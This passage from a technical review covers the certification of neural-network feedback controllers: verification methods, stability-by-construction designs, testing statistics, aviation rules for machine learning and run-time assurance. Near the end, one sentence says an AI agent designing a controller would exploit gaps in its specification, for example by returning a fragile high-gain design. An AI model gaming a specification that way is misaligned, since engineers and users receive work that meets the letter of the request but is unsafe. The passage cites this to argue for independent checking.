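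The number of boxes is the main limit on the method. Cutting every axis into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two states, a million for six, and a trillion for twelve. The quadrotor has six states, or twelve with an estimator, because the estimation errors count as states. A verifier avoids most of the cuts by splitting boxes only where its bounds are too loose. The quadrotor has since become a test problem for verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) gave entrants 100 seconds for each randomly chosen part of the state space with full measurements, and 200 seconds with the estimator.

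### Adding model error to the search

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, compare the two kinds of proof and add model error to the second. Their plant is a pendulum with two states and a torque limit just large enough to hold it horizontal. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. Instead of a Lyapunov function they use a storage function, which may rise only as fast as a disturbance supplies energy.

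In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the torque limit acts on the motor. The certificate proves that the state never leaves the certified region and that the gain from disturbance to state is at most 100. In the second experiment, the true torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25% at every moment. The areas below are in radians times radians per second, and the times include training.

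| Method | Area, disturbance | Minutes | Area, 25% input error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI with quadratic constraints | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Branch and bound, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

An ellipse of area 0.16 could reach 0.1 radians and 0.5 radians per second from the resting point, and one of area 12.5 could reach 1 radian and 4 radians per second. The first two rows describe the same machine, so the 51-fold difference between 0.16 and 8.2 comes entirely from the method of proof. Training the networks then increases the area by about half.

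The comparison puts the LMI at some disadvantage, because the solver could enlarge or shrink the region but not change the shape of the storage function. That shape came from an earlier design step for the pendulum without a torque limit, and a search over all quadratic storage functions might have certified more. Branch and bound leaves less room for improvement. After training, the gradient search found no violations up to an area of 13.1, so the looseness of the verifier's bounds reduced the certified area by at most about 5%.

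The gain limit of 100 is weak because it would allow the largest steady disturbance, 0.075 newton metres, to hold the state at a distance of 7.5, far outside the certified region. The proof that the state cannot leave that region is the stronger result.

The 25% error also covers less than a disk margin does. The limit applies at each moment separately, so the error must be zero whenever the command is zero. This includes every actuator with a strength between 75% and 125% of nominal, even if the strength changes with time, but excludes an actuator with a lag, which keeps pushing after the command has stopped. Junnarkar and colleagues name integral quadratic constraints, which can describe such errors, as the next step.

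### Controllers that are stable by construction

Checking stability becomes unnecessary if every setting of the network's weights gives a stable loop. For linear plants, this idea goes back to the Youla parameterisation, in which a stable system Q acts on the model's prediction error. Zames used this structure in 1981 for stable plants. For an unstable plant, the parameterisation also needs an ordinary stabilising controller.

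On the small plant, let the copy have state x̂ and correct itself at the rate 2(x - x̂), and let the controller be u = -2x̂ + q, where q is the output of Q. If the model is exact, the prediction error e = x - x̂ obeys

de/dt = -e

whatever the controller does. The input to Q therefore dies away and, since Q is stable, so does its output. This argument does not require Q to be linear. Ruigang Wang, Ian Manchester and colleagues use recurrent equilibrium networks for Q, in work published in 2022 and 2023. These are implicit networks with memory, with weights arranged so that every choice of the free parameters gives a stable system. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the parameters freely, because no step leads to an unstable loop.

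Model error makes it necessary to limit the gain of Q again. If the actuator delivers m times the command, the equation becomes de/dt = -e + (m - 1)u, and the output of Q now affects its own input. For an actuator that is 10% too weak, the gain from q to e is 1/6, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the gain of Q is below 6. For one that is 20% too weak, this bound falls to 1. At 25%, the loop is on the edge of instability even without Q. Recurrent equilibrium networks can have a built-in limit on their gain, so the designer can decide in advance how much freedom in Q to give up for robustness.

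Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, build the guarantee into the network's last layer. They first design a robust linear controller with an LMI, which also supplies a Lyapunov function xᵀPx. At each state, they calculate the set of inputs that make this function fall fast enough under the worst permitted disturbance. The last layer then moves the network's output to the nearest point in that set.

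Suppose a disturbance of up to half the size of x acts on the small plant, and x² has to fall at least as fast as e^(-t). For positive x, the permitted inputs are those with u ≤ -2x. If the network outputs -4x, the layer leaves it unchanged, and if it outputs -0.5x, the layer changes it to -2x. The linear controller's input is always permitted, so the layer always has a valid choice. In the simplest class of problems, a single ReLU makes the whole correction, so gradients can pass through the layer during training.

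Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems, including a cart with a pole, a planar quadrotor and a small power grid. They ran every controller under ordinary conditions and again with a disturbance that they optimised to hurt that particular controller. The costs for two of the systems were:

| Controller | Quadrotor, ordinary | Quadrotor, worst case | Five-state system, ordinary | Five-state system, worst case |
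|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the layer | 7.7 | 137.6 | 21 | unstable |
| Robust linear controller | 13.8 | 64.8 | 253 | 1,009 |
| Network with the layer | 8.3 | 26.5 | 33 | 2,321 |

The networks in the table were trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. On the quadrotor, the layer reduces performance only slightly under ordinary conditions and improves it greatly in the worst case. On the five-state system, the network with the layer stays stable, but its cost under attack is more than twice that of the linear controller. The layer guarantees that the Lyapunov function decreases, but it does not limit the cost along the way. Robust adversarial training, which comes without a proof, became unstable under the optimised disturbance on both five-state systems tested.

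The guarantee also depends on a linear model of each plant that treats the nonlinear remainder as a disturbance. For the quadrotor and the cart, the bounds on that remainder hold only near the equilibrium. Donti and colleagues therefore started those simulations in a smaller region, from which the state provably never reaches a point where the bounds fail. The layer also rules out any input that would make the chosen Lyapunov function rise even briefly, even if the loop would settle faster afterwards.

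### The largest systems so far

| Method | Largest system | Model error in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the derivatives of the whole network | Power grid with ten generators, 20 states | Nonlinear terms, while angles stay within 60 degrees |
| Sector constraint for each neuron | Car steering model, 4 states | Uncertain actuator |
| LMI for an implicit network without memory | One state, two neurons | None |
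| Learned Lyapunov function, branch and bound | Planar quadrotor, 6 states, or 12 with the estimation errors | None |
| Learned storage function, branch and bound | Pendulum, 2 states plus 2 in the controller | 25% error in the torque |
| Corrective last layer | Planar quadrotor, 6 states | Disturbances limited in proportion to the state and input |

Methods that check a trained network handle smaller systems when they describe the network more exactly. The method that uses only the network's derivatives handles 20 states, but its proof must hold for every network with those derivatives, so it permits only gentle corrections to an existing controller. Branch and bound uses the exact network and certifies much larger regions, but takes minutes or hours for a pendulum. Controllers built on the Youla parameterisation do not fit in the table because the trained network needs no checking. They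 scale as far as ordinary linear design, but the guarantee requires a plant that is linear up to a small error.

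## Why learned controllers rarely have comparable certificates

The neural controllers that have proofs control simulated plants with at most 20 states, and several of the proofs ignore model error. Developers also train policies for machines with legs, hands and cameras, but seldom publish proofs for them. There are four likely reasons: these machines have no usable nominal model, the checks take a lot of computation, training maximises something other than a robustness margin, and some published guarantees rely on sampled data. The lack of a model is the main reason, because it rules out even the certificates that take the least computation.

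### Contact and cameras

Suppose a motor pushes a robot finger with a mass of 1 kilogram. In free air, the transfer function from force to position is 1/s². Against a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it is 1/(s² + 10,000). At every frequency below 100 radians per second, the free response is negative and the contact response is positive. If the relative error is below 100%, the disk of possible responses around a nominal model cannot contain two numbers of opposite sign. Every nominal model is therefore at least 100% wrong about either free motion or contact at these frequencies, where the designer most needs feedback.

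This rules out a proof by the small-gain test, but other proofs are still possible. A controller that acts like a spring and a damper stabilises the finger in both cases. Zames's positivity theorem, which limits phase instead of gain, extends the result to any surface that only stores or absorbs energy.

Walking, or turning an object in the hand, is harder to certify because the machine has to make and break contacts in a useful order. A robot with four point feet can have 16 different combinations of feet on the ground. A hand with 20 possible contact points has about a million combinations, each with its own equations. A simulator can solve these equations step by step, which is enough to train a policy, but it does not provide a single model with a small bound on its error.

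When a controller relies on a camera, the measurement is the difficult part. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which depend on the lighting, the background and dirt on the lens as well as on the plant's state. No compact formula describes that dependence. An engineer can still prove that the controller u = -2x̂ stabilises the small plant dx/dt = x + u if x̂, a vision network's estimate of the state, always has a relative error below, say, 45%. But the evidence that the error stays below 45% for every image the camera might take has to come from test images.

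### The cost of checking

Even with a good model, computing time is an obstacle. In Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum experiment with a 25% torque error, training took 19 minutes and verification took 96. Halving each axis of the state space once gives 16 boxes for that four-state loop, but 69 billion for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, which has 36 states (18 positions and 18 velocities).

This difficulty applies to proofs that cover a large region. Near a resting point, an engineer can replace a smooth network by its slopes there and compute ordinary margins, much as the linear stage of flight-control clearance does. Even a network with millions of weights has only one slope for each pair of input and output. For example, u = -3 tanh(x) has slope -3 at zero and so tolerates the loss of up to two thirds of the actuator's strength. This margin holds only for small offsets, and halving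 the actuator's strength shrinks the region of attraction from |x| < 2.98 to |x| < 1.29.

The amount of computation verification requires therefore limits how large a region a proof can cover, and without a model even the local calculation is impossible. Designs that need no checking afterwards, such as those built on the Youla parameterisation, also start from a model of the plant.

### Rewards and measured margins

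Training maximises reward, but controllers with the same reward can have very different margins. For the small plant under white noise, the gains 1.9 and 3.2 both have an average cost of about 2.56. The first tolerates a 47% loss of actuator strength and a delay of 0.63 seconds, while the second tolerates a 69% loss and a delay of 0.41 seconds. In an extreme case, policy search on Doyle's plant found nearly optimal but very fragile controllers.

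The remedy is to make the margin part of the objective, which can be done without a model of the system. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) measured margins by experiment on a Furuta pendulum, which is attached to a motorised arm that turns horizontally. A controller with four adjustable gains had to balance the pendulum upright. To find the gain margin, the program multiplied the controller's commands by a factor, checked whether the pendulum stayed up, and narrowed the range of factors by binary search. It found the delay margin the same way, by delaying the measurements. It then used a statistical model of all results so far to choose the next controller to try.

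They trained five controllers in simulation with each of three objectives and ran every controller five times on the hardware. The table gives the share of runs in which the pendulum fell.

| Test on the hardware | Reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pendulum | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise added to the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise added to the angle sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
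| 2 grams added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The reward-only controllers mostly failed on the unmodified machine, so ordinary differences between simulator and hardware were enough to make them fail. The team also trained one controller of each kind directly on the hardware. With 9 grams added, the reward-only controller failed every run and the one trained for gain margin failed none. With 5 grams and noise added, neither failed, and the reward-only controller earned the higher reward.

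These measured margins are estimates from five-second trials. A controller passed a trial if, during the last second, the pendulum stayed within 4 degrees of vertical and the arm within 8 degrees of its target. An unstable loop with a pole at +0.1 turns a deviation of 1 degree into only 1.6 degrees in five seconds, so it passes. The team ran longer simulations of the best candidates and discarded some that had looked stable. Turchetta and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee on the estimation error, and that gain and delay margins may not fully describe robustness.

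### A stability guarantee from sampled data

Some work claims more. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, train a policy together with a neural Lyapunov function L and an adversary that pushes on the plant. Their theorem is about a cost c, the distance from the target, and a disturbance w. It requires L to lie between two multiples of c, and it requires

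average of [L(next state) - L(state)] < average of [η‖w‖ - a·c]

where η and a are positive constants. The averages run over the states that the loop visits in the long run. The conclusion is that the loop is stable and that its gain from disturbance to cost is at most η/a.

The theorem assumes that the distribution of states settles to a limit, which already excludes the most obvious kind of instability, a loop that diverges from its starting states. This assumption also makes the theorem's condition impossible to satisfy. Once the distribution has settled, the average of L is the same from one step to the next, so the left side of the condition is zero. The condition must hold for all disturbances up to some size, including w = 0, where it requires zero to be less than -a times the average cost. No loop can meet this requirement because the cost is never negative. If "less than" is relaxed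 to "at most", the condition requires the average cost to be zero, which is the stability result the theorem was supposed to prove.

A separate gap is that the gain bound concerns the total cost over all time, while the condition concerns the long-run average. Total costs of 5 and 5,000 both average to zero over infinitely many steps.

Training does not establish that the theorem's inequality holds, because it penalises violations only on random batches of stored transitions. The theorem requires the inequality for every permitted distribution of starting states and every permitted disturbance. Samples can miss instability outside the range they cover. In the one-neuron loop dx/dt = x - 3 tanh(x), for example, x² decreases at every one of a million states sampled between -1 and 1, but the state grows without bound if it starts at 3.5.

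The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. On a simulated cart with a pole, the policy recovered from pushes four to six times as large as its strongest action, while the other methods almost always failed. It also kept the pole up for most combinations of pole length from 0.2 to 2.0 and cart mass from 0.4 to 2.0, after training on only one. A linear-quadratic controller did better for short poles on light carts.

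### What testing can show

The 3/n rule for accident-free flight hours applies to any series of independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1-p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For the 25 pendulum runs without a fall, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%. This limit is optimistic because runs that share a controller and a pendulum are not independent.

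Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 4.7 billion hours if one failure occurs. Retraining the controller resets the count, because the earlier hours come from a different controller.

A simulator can supply the hours. Running 10,000 copies at a thousand times real speed produces three billion simulated hours in 300 real ones. The resulting bound applies only to the machines and conditions that the simulator draws at random. Suppose the simulator varies the small plant's actuator strength between 60% and 140% of nominal, with u = -2x. No run fails, however many there are, but the loop is unstable with an actuator at 45%. A robustness proof would have given the actuator strength at which the loop loses stability.

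Testing on the real machine, unlike a proof or a simulation, includes effects missing from every model, such as the feedback through the B-52's control column.

Engineers also learn less from standard software tests when the software is a neural network. Aviation software normally has to meet a requirement for structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, written by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer from the perspective of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a network because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree.

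### Aviation rules for machine learning in 2026

In conventional certification, engineers derive requirements for each component from those of the aircraft and trace every line of code back to a requirement. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that learning breaks this traceability, because thousands of network weights cannot be traced to anything the designer asked for. It also says that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

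Regulators grade components by the harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Flight controls whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft belong at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept learned components only if they are below level B and come from offline supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples before the product enters service.

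The industry standard in preparation has the same limits. According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning without adaptation in service, up to level C. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027.

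EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and will be extended to reinforcement learning later. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

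The FAA decides case by case. Its first example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function at level D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted this as a way of showing compliance. The network was only part of a larger system, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

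Regulators ask for evidence about the network more than about the closed loop. The FAA lists six properties, including the expected error, the completeness of the data, and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, but none is a property of the closed loop. EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model performs on new data. Only the sensitivity comes close to a stability argument, because a limit on a network's slopes can serve as the gain bound in a small-gain proof. The older margin requirements for flight controls would also apply to a learned controller, so it would need evidence about both the network and the closed loop.

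Developers of cockpit AI mostly avoid the problem by leaving the pilot in charge. Ryan describes a system from the Spanish company Kairós that organises information and compares options for the crew, while the pilot makes every decision. Such systems provide little evidence about a network that moves the control surfaces itself.

### Do certificates matter?

Engineers who object to requiring certificates can point out that learned policies perform tasks for which no certified design exists. Han and colleagues cite legged robots and autonomous driving, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Requiring a proof would rule out such systems, and the alternative may be a human who also lacks a certificate.

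A certificate also applies only to the model it was derived from. The Gripen's margins, for example, did not prevent crashes in which the actuators reached their speed limit. Conventional practice also relies on experience, which produced the customary margin figures. Certified networks can perform worse than uncertified ones, as in the example of the cart with the flexible rod. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one practitioner says that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique implements it.

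A certificate's assumptions are written down, so other people can check them. If a proof covers multiplicative errors up to a given curve, an engineer can measure the next machine's frequency response and check whether its error lies within that curve. After an actuator change, the engineer can compare the new lag with the limit. For a policy that has passed 10,000 tests, the engineer can only tell whether a new actuator is covered by testing again. Written assumptions also make bad proofs easier to find. For example, a few lines of algebra are enough to show that the condition of Han and colleagues cannot hold.

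The strength of this reply depends on the uncertainty set. A hard disk drive manufacturer can measure many copies, so the set can reflect real variation between drives, and a certificate is much better evidence than a test record. For a robot hand that handles unfamiliar objects, any set simple enough for a proof would probably exclude most of what the hand will encounter. Extensive testing on real objects is better evidence in that case, and a certificate could give false comfort. Behaviour is a sound criterion for both systems, but verifying it means covering untested conditions, as a proof does.

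### Learned parts inside certified loops

A machine can use a learned policy and still have a guarantee if a simpler certified controller can take over. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a monitor tracks the state and switches to the certified controller before the learned policy can do irreparable damage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance among other ways to reduce the risk.

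On the small plant with an actuator that cannot push harder than 1, the backup u = -2x recovers from any offset below 1, and no controller recovers from a larger one. Suppose the monitor checks the state every T seconds. In the worst case, the learned policy pushes outwards with full force between two checks, which takes the state from b to (b + 1)e^T - 1. This stays below 1 if

b < 2e^(-T) - 1

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it can leave the policy in control up to an offset of 0.81, but this limit drops to 0.21 if it checks every 0.5 seconds. If the actuator might deliver only 80% of its force, the backup recovers only from offsets below 0.8, and a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds has to switch to the backup at 0.65.

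The monitor's guarantee holds whatever the network does, so it survives retraining. A small-gain proof that covers every network with limited slopes also survives retraining, but a test record or a branch-and-bound proof for one set of weights does not. However, the monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of the state and a model accurate enough to predict where the backup controller still works. If a camera is the only sensor, the monitor depends on the same uncertified vision as the policy.

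An AI agent can also design a conventional linear controller without being part of the control loop itself. An engineer can then compute the norm, and the result does not depend on how the agent found the controller. The specification has to be right, because an agent will exploit whatever it omits. Asked for large gain and phase margins on the small plant, an agent could return the high-gain controller u = -100x, which a delay of 16 milliseconds destabilises. The weighted small-gain test for delays up to 0.1 seconds rejects that controller and accepts u = -kx only for k between 1 and 7.5.

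This division of labour works for plants with a usable model. Engineers could already certify designs for those plants manually, so it mainly saves effort. For a robotic hand or a walking robot, the agent would first have to supply a model and a defensible limit on the model's error, and the evidence for that limit would again come from measurements.
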